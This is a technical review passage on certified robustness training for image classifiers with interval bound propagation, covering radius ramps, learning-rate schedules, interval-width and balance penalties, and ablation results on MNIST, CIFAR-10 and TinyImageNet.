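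In 2018, small batches alone were not enough for Gowal and colleagues to match their published result. Training for 350 epochs with batches of 50, or 350,000 steps, gave a certified accuracy of 28.30%, compared with the published 32.04% from their exact solver. However, Shi and colleagues got 30.57% in 160 epochs from a CNN-7 with default initial weights, no normalization and no penalties. That beats the 3,200-epoch result for plain IBP, so part of the improvement must come from the rest of their setup, such as the smoothed ramp, the learning rate or the clipping of large gradients.

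#### Is it the ramp that needs the time?

Increasing training from 70 to 160 epochs raised the certified accuracy of the complete method by 3.2 points and that of normalized IBP by 2.9. Without normalization the gain was only 0.8 points, so normalization made the extra epochs more useful. These comparisons don't isolate the ramp's contribution, because the ramp grew from 20 to 80 epochs while the full-radius phase also grew, from 49 to 79.

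The TinyImageNet runs of Shi and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of ramp length. They trained for 80 epochs in total and raised the radius to 1/255 over either 10 or 20 of them. For CNN-7, the longer ramp changed certified accuracy from 17.08% to 17.16% with normalized IBP and from 17.55% to 17.64% with the complete method. Clean accuracy rose by 0.8 to 0.9 points. The largest effect was on a ResNeXt trained with CROWN-IBP, whose certified accuracy rose from 10.89% to 13.57%. These are single runs at a small radius, but they suggest that once a ramp is long enough for stable training, lengthening it has little effect on certified accuracy.

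Other kinds of network may need a longer schedule. Shi and colleagues tried shortening the schedule for a network whose neurons compute distances instead of weighted sums. Its published certified accuracy was 35.10% after 800 epochs, but it reached only 31.56% when they scaled every phase down to fit 160 epochs. A ramp length that works for CNN-7 is therefore only a starting point for other architectures.

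### When to lower the learning rate

Both groups keep the learning rate constant until the ramp ends. The table lists when each event happens, in thousands of steps for Gowal and colleagues and in epochs for Shi and colleagues. "ImageNet" here is a version with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Run | Ramp starts | Ramp ends | First decay | Second decay | Training ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
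| Gowal, MNIST (thousand steps) | 2 | 12 | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| Gowal, CIFAR-10 (thousand steps) | 5 | 55 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| Gowal, ImageNet (thousand steps) | 10 | 110 | 120 | 180 | 200 |
| Shi, MNIST (epochs) | 0 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Shi, CIFAR-10 (epochs) | 1 | 81 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| Shi, TinyImageNet (epochs) | 1 | 21 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Gowal and colleagues start with a learning rate of 0.001 and divide it by 10 at each decay, while Shi and colleagues start at 0.0005 and divide by 5.

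Neither paper tests an earlier decay, but the reason for waiting is fairly clear. During ramp-up the loss changes at every step, and the weights must keep moving to tighten the bounds. Adam's steps are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so dividing the rate by 5 mid-ramp would slow the tightening about fivefold while the radius kept rising at the same speed. This would act much like a ramp that is too steep. Lengthening a ramp without changing the total number of epochs may therefore require moving the decay points as well.

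### Training beyond the test radius

For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained at 1.1 times the test radius, or 8.8/255 for a test at 8/255, and Zhang and colleagues copied this. On MNIST, the best training radius was up to twice the test radius. Among networks trained at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the best one for a test at 0.1 was trained at 0.2, and the best for tests at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 was trained at 0.4. Gowal and colleagues report that training at larger radii makes robustness generalize better to new images.

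Shi and colleagues train at the test radius on CIFAR-10 but keep the larger radii on MNIST. They found that the factor of 1.1 made little difference on CIFAR-10, and they note that Lee and colleagues observed the same in 2021.

Overfitting probably explains why the datasets differ. A network can be certified on nearly all the MNIST training images, so a harder training task leaves it a larger margin for error on new ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified networks are hard to fit even to the training images, and a larger radius makes that harder. The larger radius also lowers clean accuracy on MNIST, from 98.94% when training at 0.2 to 98.34% at 0.4. The network trained at 0.4 has this lower accuracy even when the test radius is only 0.2. Kaulen and colleagues revisited these choices in 2026 by tuning the training radius together with κ and the ramp length.

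### What the convergence theorem covers

The theorem of Wang and colleagues gives conditions under which IBP training succeeds without any ramp. It concerns a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and a single output that separates two classes:

f(x) = (1/√m) × Σ aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ · x).

The output weights aᵣ are fixed random signs. The hidden weights wᵣ start as standard Gaussians and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The training set has n images with d pixels each, and the pixel values lie between ε and 1. No image may be too close to all black, and no two images may be multiples of each other, even after perturbation.

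The proof relies on a number λ₀ that measures how independently training can raise the margins of different images. It is positive under these assumptions. For an allowed failure probability δ, and leaving out constants, the final steps of the proof require

- a radius ε below δ²λ₀² / (d^2.5 n⁴)
- a width m of at least (d^1.5 n⁴ / (δ²λ₀² − ε d^2.5 n⁴))².

A further upper limit on ε keeps most neurons from changing state. Under these conditions, the certified loss falls exponentially, and IBP eventually certifies every training image. The theorem's width condition has a plus sign where the proof has a minus sign. Only the minus sign is consistent with Wang and colleagues' remark that larger radii require wider networks.

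The argument holds only while the weights stay close to their starting values. A wider network can train for longer before they move too far, and the available time grows like √m. The time needed depends on the initial certified loss, which can contain a term proportional to ε√m because each hidden neuron adds interval width. If ε is zero, that term vanishes and training can always finish in time if the network is wide enough. If ε is too large, the time needed grows as fast as the time available, and no width is enough for the proof. This growth in interval width is the two-layer version of the explosion that makes it hard to start training deep networks.

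The theorem permits only a very small radius. Wang and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST images of twos and fives. There are about 11,000 of these images, each with 784 pixels. Ignoring constants, the first condition would require a radius below 10⁻¹⁸, even with the largest λ₀ that such images allow, so the theorem can't be used to choose a radius in practice.

In their experiments, training failed at more ordinary radii. They trained two-layer networks for 70 epochs at a fixed radius. At 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons, and at larger radii the networks did no better than guessing. Gowal and colleagues used a ramp to reach a radius of 0.4 on all ten digits, but they also used deeper networks and a different optimizer.

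The theorem supports a radius schedule only at the very start of the ramp, when the radius is close to zero. It assumes random initial weights, but training has already changed the weights by each later stage. The proof also requires the weights to stay close to their initial values, whereas a ramp in a deep network works by changing them until the intervals are thousands of times narrower. The theorem gives no safe speed for raising the radius, and training may still succeed at a radius above the limit, even though the proof fails there. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of a rising radius and the extension to deeper networks to future work.

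## Penalties on loose bounds and dead neurons

Increasing the radius slowly allows more time for training to narrow the intervals. However, the certified loss barely depends on the intervals when the radius is small, and it tends to switch neurons off when the radius is large. Shi and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the loss while the radius is zero or rising. A width penalty discourages wide intervals in the hidden layers, and a balance penalty increases the loss when a layer depends too little on its active neurons.

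### The width penalty

Let Δ₀ be the average interval width of the input pixels, and Δᵢ the average width at the ReLUs of hidden layer i, both over the current batch. For a network with m hidden layers, the width penalty is

(1/(τm)) × Σ max(0, τ − Δ₀/Δᵢ),

where the tolerance τ lies between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues fix it at 0.5. A layer then adds nothing until its intervals are more than 1/τ, or two, times as wide as the input's. If they are ten times as wide, the ratio Δ₀/Δᵢ is 0.1 and the layer adds (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.5m) = 0.8/m. No layer can add more than 1/m, so the whole penalty stays between 0 and 1.

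Shrinking the radius narrows the input and hidden intervals together, so the ratio hardly changes and the penalty can act from the first epoch. At a radius of zero the ratio would be 0/0, so an implementation presumably needs a tiny positive radius during warm-up.

The next table shows how much one layer adds at τ = 0.5 and how much that amount falls if the layer's intervals become 1% narrower. Both columns are in units of 1/m.

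| Layer width ÷ input width | Penalty | Reduction from 1% narrower intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999998 | 0.00000002 |

The penalty barely changes with interval width where the bounds have exploded. The growth factors calculated earlier for a normalized CNN-7 with IBP initialization imply that the intervals start about 4 times as wide as the input's in the first layer, 65 times in the second and 70 million times in the sixth. The penalty would start at about 0.91, and nearly all of its gradient would come from the first two layers. It probably tightens the early layers first, which also narrows the intervals in later layers until the penalty has a useful gradient there too. In the training curves of Shi and colleagues, the penalty fell faster when it was part of the loss, and faster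 still in the early epochs with IBP initialization.

### Why the width penalty needs normalization

Suppose a network has no normalization and zero biases, and the intervals in one of its later layers are ten times as wide as the input's. Dividing the first layer's weights by 5 reduces the later layer's intervals to twice the input's width, which cuts the later layer's penalty from 0.8/m to zero. But the clean values also shrink fivefold, so the network still certifies the same images. Shi and colleagues warn that without normalization, training may lower the penalty in this trivial way.

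Batch normalization cancels the effect of dividing the weights by 5, so training has to narrow the intervals relative to the spread of the clean values to lower the penalty. This works only if the penalty uses the widths after normalization. If it used the widths before normalization, shrinking the weights would still lower the penalty without changing anything else in the network.

Normalization leaves one way around the penalty, which is to shrink its learned scale and shift. Halving both in one layer halves the widths at that layer's ReLUs, but the next layer's normalization cancels the change. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.0005, halving a scale that starts at 1 takes about 1,000 steps, or less than three epochs on CIFAR-10. Logging the learned scales along with the widths is therefore worthwhile.

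### The balance penalty

The balance penalty compares how much the active and inactive neurons contribute to a layer's mean and variance. It uses the centre c of each neuron's interval before the ReLU, and the layer's average centre c̄:

- a = the sum of c over the active neurons, divided by the sum of −c over the inactive ones
- v = the sum of (c − c̄)² over the active neurons, divided by the same sum over the inactive ones.

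Both ratios are 1 when the two groups contribute equally. The penalty is

(1/(τm)) × Σ [max(0, τ − min(a, 1/a)) + max(0, τ − min(v, 1/v))],

summed over the hidden layers. At τ = 0.5, it acts when either ratio falls below 0.5 or rises above 2. A ratio of 0.2 adds (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.5m) = 0.6/m, and so does a ratio of 5.

Two invented layers of ten neurons show why both ratios are needed.

| | Layer P | Layer Q |
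|---|---|---|
| Active neurons | two, centred at 0.5 | one, centred at 5 |
| Inactive neurons | five, centred at −1 | five, centred at −1 |
| Unstable neurons | three, centred at 0 | four, centred at 0 |
| Average centre | −0.4 | 0 |
| a | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 |
| v | 1.62 ÷ 1.80 = 0.9 | 25 ÷ 5 = 5 |
| Penalty | 0.6/m | 0.6/m |

In layer P, the active neurons contribute too little to the mean. In layer Q, a single large neuron balances the mean, and the problem shows up only in the variance ratio.

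Unlike the clean and certified losses, the balance penalty can give dead neurons a nonzero gradient. It uses the interval before the ReLU, so when a is too low, the gradient pushes the centres of all inactive neurons, including dead ones, up towards zero.

This penalty cannot revive a layer whose neurons are all dead. Shi and colleagues apply it only when there is at least one active and one inactive neuron, because the ratios are otherwise zero or undefined. For the same reason, it does little at the start of training, when almost every neuron is unstable.

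Equal contributions also don't require equal numbers. Even with both penalties, about three quarters of CNN-7's neurons were inactive after training on CIFAR-10.

### How strongly to apply them

The full training loss is

certified loss + λ × (width penalty + balance penalty), with λ = λ₀ × (1 − ε/ε_target),

where ε_target is the final training radius. The weight λ starts at λ₀ and reaches zero when the ramp ends, so the full-radius phase uses only the certified loss. By then the certified loss itself depends strongly on the interval widths, and a permanent penalty could limit what the network learns.

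For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues use λ₀ = 0.5 in their main experiments. The balance penalty can reach 2, so the two penalties together can add at most 1.5 to the loss, compared with a loss of 2.30 for guessing among ten classes. On an 80-epoch smoothed ramp with the fourth-power shape assumed earlier, λ falls to about 0.46 after 20 epochs, 0.31 after 40 and 0.15 after 60. The extra computation lengthens a ramp-up epoch of CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 modestly, from 54.8 to 64.0 seconds.

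To test how much λ₀ matters, they trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 160 epochs, with five runs for each value.

| λ₀ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Standard deviation of certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46.97% | 33.56% | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 46.92% | 33.46% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 48.28% | 34.42% | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 49.02% | 34.58% | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 46.20% | 33.09% | 0.26 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that their method is not very sensitive to λ₀. That is fair for values between 0.5 and 1.0, where certified accuracy differs by less than the variation between runs. Over the whole range, though, it differs by 1.5 points. Choosing λ₀ = 2.0 would give up nearly all of the complete method's gain over the 32.99% reached by normalized IBP with default weights and no penalties.

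On TinyImageNet they use λ₀ = 0.1 and attribute the lower value to the smaller radius of 1/255. The radius can't be the whole explanation, because they use λ₀ = 0.5 for both MNIST at radius 0.4 and CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, although the first radius is almost 13 times the second. A new dataset therefore requires at least a short search for λ₀.

The penalties made no significant difference to CROWN-IBP, which is less biased towards switching neurons off. In one comparison, CROWN-IBP kept about 19% of neurons active without penalties, more than the improved IBP method did with them.

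### Penalizing absolute widths

Before these penalties, Morawiecki and colleagues had added a simpler one to the mixture of clean and certified loss:

Σ ‖uₖ − lₖ‖²,

where lₖ and uₖ are the lower and upper bounds at layer k. They wanted training to converge faster and to depend less on the exact schedule. They expected that a gradient from every layer, not only the last, would stabilize the early epochs, and that narrow hidden intervals would make narrow output intervals easier to reach.

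This penalty has no tolerance, adjustable weight or fading. It measures absolute widths, so for fixed network weights it grows with the square of the radius. It is close to zero at the start of the ramp and strongest at the end, the reverse of the later width penalty. An exploded interval 19,000 wide, as in the fully connected layer of an untrained CNN-7, adds about 360 million to the squared penalty, and narrowing it by 1% removes about 7 million. The same narrowing would barely change the penalty of Shi and colleagues.

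The squared penalty sped up training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it raised certified accuracy after 100 epochs by more than 20 points over plain IBP, with similar clean accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the gain was 20 points after 50 epochs but about 10 after 100. Morawiecki and colleagues also found that the widths of the hidden-layer bounds settled sooner, at values a few orders of magnitude lower.

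The final results are mixed, and they appear only in the longer 2019 version of the paper. The table lists certified accuracy for the three network sizes that Gowal and colleagues had used.

| Test setting | Network | Plain IBP | With the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | Small | 79.26% | 78.69% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Medium | 82.50% | 83.47% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Large | 84.99% | 84.42% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | Small | 39.13% | 46.03% |
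| SVHN, 8/255 | Medium | 44.05% | 45.68% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | Large | 47.63% | 40.84% |

Morawiecki and colleagues suspect that the original schedule was too long for their largest network and caused overfitting. A penalty that never fades could also be the cause. The large SVHN network's clean accuracy fell from 80.00% to 57.38%, and the small MNIST network's fell from 97.38% to 92.76%.

Their CIFAR-10 results are harder to believe. They report 39.88% certified accuracy at 8/255 for the smallest network, which has only two convolutional layers, and lower accuracy for the larger ones. CNN-7 trained with IBP reaches only about 35%, even when evaluated with a complete verifier. The version published in 2020 omits the table of final results, so faster convergence is the better-supported benefit.

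### A second way for a neuron to be robust

A different approach is to change the activation function. A leaky ReLU gives negative inputs a small slope instead of replacing them with zero, so gradients can still pass through the neuron. The *parameterized ramp* from *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* is a leaky ReLU that also levels off above a point r, which training adjusts separately for each neuron.

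The upper flat part lets a neuron stop passing on interval width without outputting zero. In the earlier two-neuron network at radius 0.2, h₁ ranges from 0.6 to 1.4. If r is 0.5, the ramp maps this whole interval to 0.5. The neuron can still output zero for other images, so it can help tell classes apart without passing on any width. In an IBP-trained network with this activation, many neurons were still on the lower flat part, but a considerable number were on the upper one.

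The next table separates the effects of the leak and the upper flat part. It gives certified accuracy under IBP's bounds on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for Gowal and colleagues' largest architecture. Where there is a leak, its slope falls from 0.01 to zero during training.

| Activation | IBP training | CROWN-IBP training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 29.19% | 33.06% |
| Leaky ReLU | 31.68% | 27.72% |
| Ramp without a leak | 31.11% | 34.76% |
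| Ramp with a leak | 32.74% | 34.81% |

The upper flat part adds 1.9 points to IBP training and 1.7 to CROWN-IBP. The leak adds 2.5 points to IBP but lowers CROWN-IBP by more than five when used alone. The ReLU figures come from earlier publications, so small differences in setup may account for some of the gains. On MNIST at radius 0.4, the ramp with a leak raised IBP's certified accuracy from 85.20% to 89.10%.

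The ramp adds one parameter per neuron, but network size probably doesn't explain the improvement, because with IBP training none of four larger ReLU networks did better than 30.44% on the same CIFAR-10 test. With the ramp, r needs careful initialization, some networks overfitted, and an epoch on MNIST took 1.09 times as long under IBP and 1.51 times as long under CROWN-IBP.

These CIFAR-10 runs took 3,200 epochs, whereas Shi and colleagues reached similar accuracy with ordinary ReLUs in 160. Neither group tested the ramp together with full normalization, IBP initialization and the two penalties, so it is unclear whether the gains would add up.

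### Penalizing unstable neurons

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, had yet another goal. They wanted exact verifiers to finish sooner, by leaving them fewer unstable neurons to split into cases. For a neuron with bounds l and u before the ReLU, their penalty is

−tanh(1 + l × u).

The product l × u is negative when the interval spans zero and positive when it does not, so the penalty favours stable neurons, whether active or inactive. In the two-neuron example, h₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.6 and has a penalty of −0.71. Shifting its interval to either [0, 0.8] (active) or [−0.8, 0] (inactive) lowers the penalty to −0.76. A layer whose neurons are nearly all dead would therefore score well on this penalty, whereas the balance penalty is meant to prevent such a layer.

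Xiao and colleagues added the penalty to adversarial training rather than to a certified loss. On MNIST at radius 0.1, one setting reduced the number of unstable neurons to 16% of the baseline and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered clean accuracy by one point. Weaker settings that lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point still made verification 4 to 13 times faster across three radii.

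The effect on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 shows what the penalty does and doesn't improve. The verifier had 120 seconds per image.

| | Without the stability penalty | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 50.69% | 40.45% |
| Accuracy under PGD attack | 31.28% | 26.78% |
| Certified accuracy | 7.09% | 20.27% |

Certified accuracy nearly tripled because the verifier finished more proofs within the time limit, even though the network withstood fewer attacks.

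Shi and colleagues write that this penalty does not improve certified training, citing an early version of the 2021 paper *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*. In the published version, Lee, Lee and colleagues say only that the penalty combined with adversarial training is less effective than other certified defences. They list 20.28% certified accuracy for this combination on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 31.56% for their own method. That comparison does not test adding the penalty to IBP training.

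That combination would probably still help little. In Shi and colleagues' normalization experiments, fewer than 3% of neurons were unstable after training, with or without normalization, so a stability penalty would have had almost no instability left to remove.

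## A complete training run and what each part contributes

Shi and colleagues combine the initialization, normalization, ramp and penalties described so far in one training recipe, which they tested most thoroughly on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Their 160-epoch run used the following settings.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Network | CNN-7, with batch normalization after every layer but the last |
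| Normalization statistics | From clean images |
| Data | Normalized images, random horizontal flips, random crops |
| Initial weights | IBP initialization |
| Loss | Certified loss from IBP bounds, plus the width and balance penalties |
| Penalty weight λ₀ and tolerance τ | 0.5 each |
| Epochs | 1 warm-up, 80 ramp-up, 79 full-radius |
| Ramp | Smoothed, from 0 to 8/255 |
| Optimizer | Adam, learning rate 0.0005 |
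| Learning-rate decay | Multiply by 0.2 at epochs 120 and 140 |
| Gradient clipping | 10 |
| Batch size | 128 |
| Verifier at test time | IBP only |

Normalizing the input images divides each pixel value by a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the radius needs the same division. Without it, a network meant to train at a radius of 8/255 would train at about 2/255. If the test code has the same mistake, the reported certified accuracy will be far too high.

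If a batch does not fit into memory and has to be split, the normalization statistics should still come from all 128 images.

### What to check at each stage

The radii in this table assume the fourth-power ramp from earlier.

| Stage | Learning rate | Signs of a healthy run |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | – | The weights' standard deviation is close to √(2π)/n in every layer, for example 0.0000765 in the fully connected one |
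| Epoch 1, radius 0 | 0.0005 | Certified loss equals clean loss; clean accuracy is well above 10% |
| Epochs 2–21, radius up to 0.6/255 | 0.0005 | The width penalty falls, and hidden intervals narrow relative to the input's |
| Epochs 22–81, radius up to 8/255 | 0.0005 | Certified accuracy at 8/255 rises even if the loss does too; the balance penalty stays low; no layer is completely inactive |
| Epochs 82–120, full radius | 0.0005 | Hidden widths settle; the penalty weight is zero |
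| Epochs 121–160, full radius | 0.0001, then 0.00002 | Both accuracies approach their final values |

An early rise in interval growth is no reason to stop a run. When Shi and colleagues used IBP initialization, interval growth was about 50% higher in the third epoch than in the first, and then it fell.

The penalties should already be active in the warm-up epoch. They lengthen that epoch from 30 to 64 seconds because they require computing interval bounds, which the loss itself does not yet use.

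At the end of training, clean accuracy should be about 48.3% and certified accuracy about 34.4%, with roughly 21% of neurons active and 76% inactive. Certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.32 points over five runs, so a result from 33.8% to 35.1% is within two standard deviations of the average.

Kaulen and colleagues retrained the 2021 configuration in their own library, CTRAIN, and got 48.04% clean and 33.63% certified accuracy. The certified accuracy is 1.3 points below the published best run, a gap nearly as large as the gain from the initialization and penalties combined, though they call the differences from published results negligible. They also evaluated the network with CROWN, which can certify fewer images than IBP on an IBP-trained network, so the shortfall may come from the verifier rather than training.

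### Cost and headline results

Shi and colleagues estimate that the full run takes 9,512 seconds on one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU from 2018, compared with 8,748 seconds for plain IBP on the same normalized network. Nearly all of the 9% difference comes from computing the penalties during ramp-up. The long runs of 2018 to 2020 took 17 to 38 times as much GPU time, on slightly different networks.

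| Method | Total epochs | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP with an extra adversarial loss, Gowal and colleagues | 3,200 | 49.49% | 31.56% |
| CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues | 3,200 | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, Xu and colleagues | 2,000 | 46.29% | 33.38% |
| Complete 2021 recipe, average of five runs | 160 | 48.28% | 34.42% |
| Complete 2021 recipe, best run | 160 | 48.94% | 34.97% |

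The result usually quoted is from the best run, which Shi and colleagues report because earlier papers had not repeated their own main experiments. The average is a better guide to what a single new run will give, and it is still a full point better than the best long run.

The results on the other datasets are similar. On MNIST at radius 0.4, the best run reached 89.18% certified accuracy after 70 epochs, compared with 87.94% for CROWN-IBP after 200. On TinyImageNet, it reached 17.64% after 80 epochs, compared with 15.86% for the best earlier result after 800, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 25.71% instead of 27.82%.

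### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts matter, Shi and colleagues trained eight versions of CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, five times each on both a 70-epoch schedule (1+20+49) and the 160-epoch one. The table gives the average certified accuracy and standard deviation over the five runs.

| Normalization | IBP initialization | Penalties | 70 epochs | 160 epochs | Gain from 90 more epochs |
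|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | None | 29.82 ± 0.18% | 30.57 ± 0.28% | 0.75 |
| Convolutions only | No | None | 28.88 ± 0.42% | 30.79 ± 0.30% | 1.91 |
| Every hidden layer | No | None | 30.12 ± 0.10% | 32.99 ± 0.29% | 2.87 |
| Every hidden layer | Yes | None | 30.40 ± 0.35% | 32.37 ± 0.34% | 1.97 |
| Every hidden layer | Yes | Width | 31.04 ± 0.49% | 33.26 ± 0.20% | 2.22 |
| Every hidden layer | Yes | Balance | 30.62 ± 0.23% | 33.54 ± 0.44% | 2.92 |
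| Every hidden layer | No | Both | 30.71 ± 0.28% | 33.66 ± 0.38% | 2.95 |
| Every hidden layer | Yes | Both | 31.19 ± 0.24% | 34.42 ± 0.32% | 3.23 |

With five runs per version, a difference of less than about 0.4 points between two averages could easily be chance.

Over 160 epochs, the remedies together add 3.9 points of verified accuracy, and normalizing every hidden layer accounts for 2.4 of them. Clean accuracy also rises, from 42.92% to 48.28%.

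On the short schedule, full normalization adds only 0.3 points, and normalizing just the convolutions makes the result almost a point worse. This may be because normalization blocks the quick ways of lowering the certified loss, so the network has to learn more useful features, which takes longer.

#### Initialization and penalties work together

In the same 160-epoch results, the four fully normalized versions with either no penalties or both penalties show how much the effect of the initialization depends on the penalties.

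| Initial weights | No penalties | Both penalties | Effect of the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 32.99% | 33.66% | +0.67 |
| IBP initialization | 32.37% | 34.42% | +2.05 |
| Effect of the initialization | −0.62 | +0.76 | |

IBP initialization lowers certified accuracy by 0.6 points without the penalties but raises it by 0.8 points with them. If the separate effects of initialization and the penalties added up, the complete recipe would reach 33.04%. It actually scores 1.4 points higher, a gap more than four times its standard error, so the interaction is very unlikely to be noise.

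As an explanation, Shi and colleagues suggest that the weaker clean signal may harm the early epochs and that the benefit of a good start fades while the radius is still far below its final value. They also suggest that the penalties keep tightening the bounds throughout the ramp and that the initialization makes the width penalty easier to minimize.

The interaction is missing from the 70-epoch results, where the initialization adds 0.3 points without the penalties and 0.5 with them. This is surprising, because a better start should matter most when there is little time to recover from a bad one. The ramp may be the reason, though nobody appears to have tested this. Its slow first quarter lasts 5 epochs on the short schedule and 20 on the long one, so the long schedule gives a weak signal more time to do harm and the penalties more time to act at nearly full weight.

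With IBP initialization, the two penalties seem to solve separate problems. Over 160 epochs, the width penalty alone adds 0.9 points, the balance penalty alone adds 1.2, and together they add 2.1. No version uses only one penalty with default initialization, so the experiment can't show which penalty depends on the initialization.

#### Without normalization, the other parts may do harm

None of the eight versions uses the initialization and penalties without normalization, but the earlier experiment on centring and scaling probably tested that combination. Its network with neither centring nor scaling reached 30.09%, slightly below the 30.57% of a network with no remedies.

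If that reading is right, the initialization and penalties worsen results by about 0.5 points in an unnormalized network, where training can satisfy the width penalty trivially, and improve them by 1.4 points in a normalized one.

Assigning each part a fixed share of the improvement therefore makes little sense. The order matters more to someone adding the parts to existing code. Batch normalization comes first, including on the hidden fully connected layer, followed by the penalties. The initialization is worth adding only after the penalties.

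#### Longer training or more remedies

The last column of the ablation table shows that extra epochs help about four times as much with the complete recipe as with no remedies. The complete recipe does better in 70 epochs than an untreated network in 160. But normalized IBP without the other remedies reaches 32.99% in 160 epochs, compared with 31.19% for the complete recipe in 70. Someone who has to simplify is therefore better off dropping the penalties than halving the schedule.

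The penalties are still worth their computing time. On the 160-epoch schedule, they add about as much training time as 14 more epochs of plain IBP. Normalized IBP gained 2.9 points from 90 extra epochs, so 14 more would probably add less than half a point. The initialization and penalties add 1.4 points.

All eight versions share the smoothed ramp, the optimizer settings, the batch size and the gradient clipping, so the ablation doesn't measure their effects. They may matter as much as the remedies, since the version with no remedies beats the plain IBP of 2018 by 4.1 points, slightly more than all the remedies together add to that version.

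### Other networks and radii

The ablation covers one network at one radius. For other settings, Shi and colleagues compare only the complete recipe with plain IBP with batch normalization, which shows the combined effect of the initialization and penalties. The MNIST runs took 70 epochs, the CIFAR-10 runs 160 and the TinyImageNet runs 80, with a 20-epoch ramp.

| Test setting | Network | Normalized IBP | Complete recipe | Gain |
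|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | CNN-7 | 87.97% | 88.97% | 1.00 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Wide-ResNet | 87.07% | 88.24% | 1.17 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | ResNeXt | 84.64% | 86.57% | 1.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 51.25% | 52.85% | 1.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 32.99% | 34.42% | 1.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide-ResNet | 32.55% | 34.09% | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNeXt | 31.72% | 33.09% | 1.37 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CNN-7 | 23.64% | 24.48% | 0.84 |
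| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 17.16% | 17.64% | 0.48 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide-ResNet | 16.83% | 17.25% | 0.42 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ResNeXt | 12.90% | 14.22% | 1.32 |

The gain is positive in every row of the table, which supports the recipe more strongly than any single figure does. On MNIST and TinyImageNet, the gain is largest for ResNeXt, where the bounds explode most severely, but on CIFAR-10 the three networks gain about equally. Even with the complete recipe, both residual networks perform worse than CNN-7 on every dataset.

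The recipe does not always make results more repeatable. With a ResNeXt, the standard deviation of certified accuracy over three runs fell from 0.94 to 0.17 points on MNIST but rose from 0.15 to 0.40 points on CIFAR-10.

### What carries over to CROWN-IBP

Batch normalization was the only part of the recipe that clearly helped CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It mainly reduced the accuracy lost to loss fusion, from 8.1 points to 1.9. Shi and colleagues report that the initialization and the penalties made no significant difference, but give no figures for those runs.

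CROWN-IBP with full normalization and loss fusion still ended about four points below the complete IBP recipe after 160 epochs, although it took 12% longer to train. Shi and colleagues think loss fusion needs a longer schedule.

The usual penalty weight may be too high for CROWN-IBP. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues found strictly better combinations of clean and certified accuracy when they lowered it. *CTBENCH*, a later paper by Mao and colleagues, nevertheless applies the whole recipe to CROWN-IBP, with a longer schedule. CROWN-IBP again trailed IBP at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%) but was ahead at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%).

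### What later methods have kept

Most of the 2021 recipe is still in use. According to Mao and colleagues, every IBP-based method in *CTBENCH* uses the initialization, the penalties and normalization before every ReLU. Kaulen and colleagues also write that all state-of-the-art methods use the penalties.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) introduces AD-CERT, which trains a network on a mixture of the IBP loss and a distillation loss. The distillation loss pushes the network's predictions on attacked images towards an adversarially trained teacher's predictions on the clean images. The next table compares AD-CERT's settings for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the 2021 settings and those of *CTBENCH*.

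| Part | 2021 recipe | *CTBENCH*, 2025 | AD-CERT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | IBP initialization | Same | Same; ordinary Kaiming weights for the teacher |
| Normalization | Every layer but the last | Same, with population statistics for testing | Same as *CTBENCH* |
| Penalty weight λ₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Epochs | 1+80+79 | 1+120+119 | 1+120+119 |
| Learning-rate decay | Epochs 120 and 140 | Epochs 200 and 220 | Epochs 200 and 220 |
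| Adam's learning rate, clipping, batch size | 0.0005, 10, 128 | Same | Same |
| Weight averaging | No | For some methods | Yes |

The main change is the longer schedule. *CTBENCH* also adds an L1 penalty, which discourages large weights, but the best penalty coefficient for plain IBP at this radius was zero. Its IBP run is therefore close to the 2021 recipe with 80 more epochs. That run reached 35.28%, 0.3 points more than the best run of 2021, and part of that gain comes from using a complete verifier.

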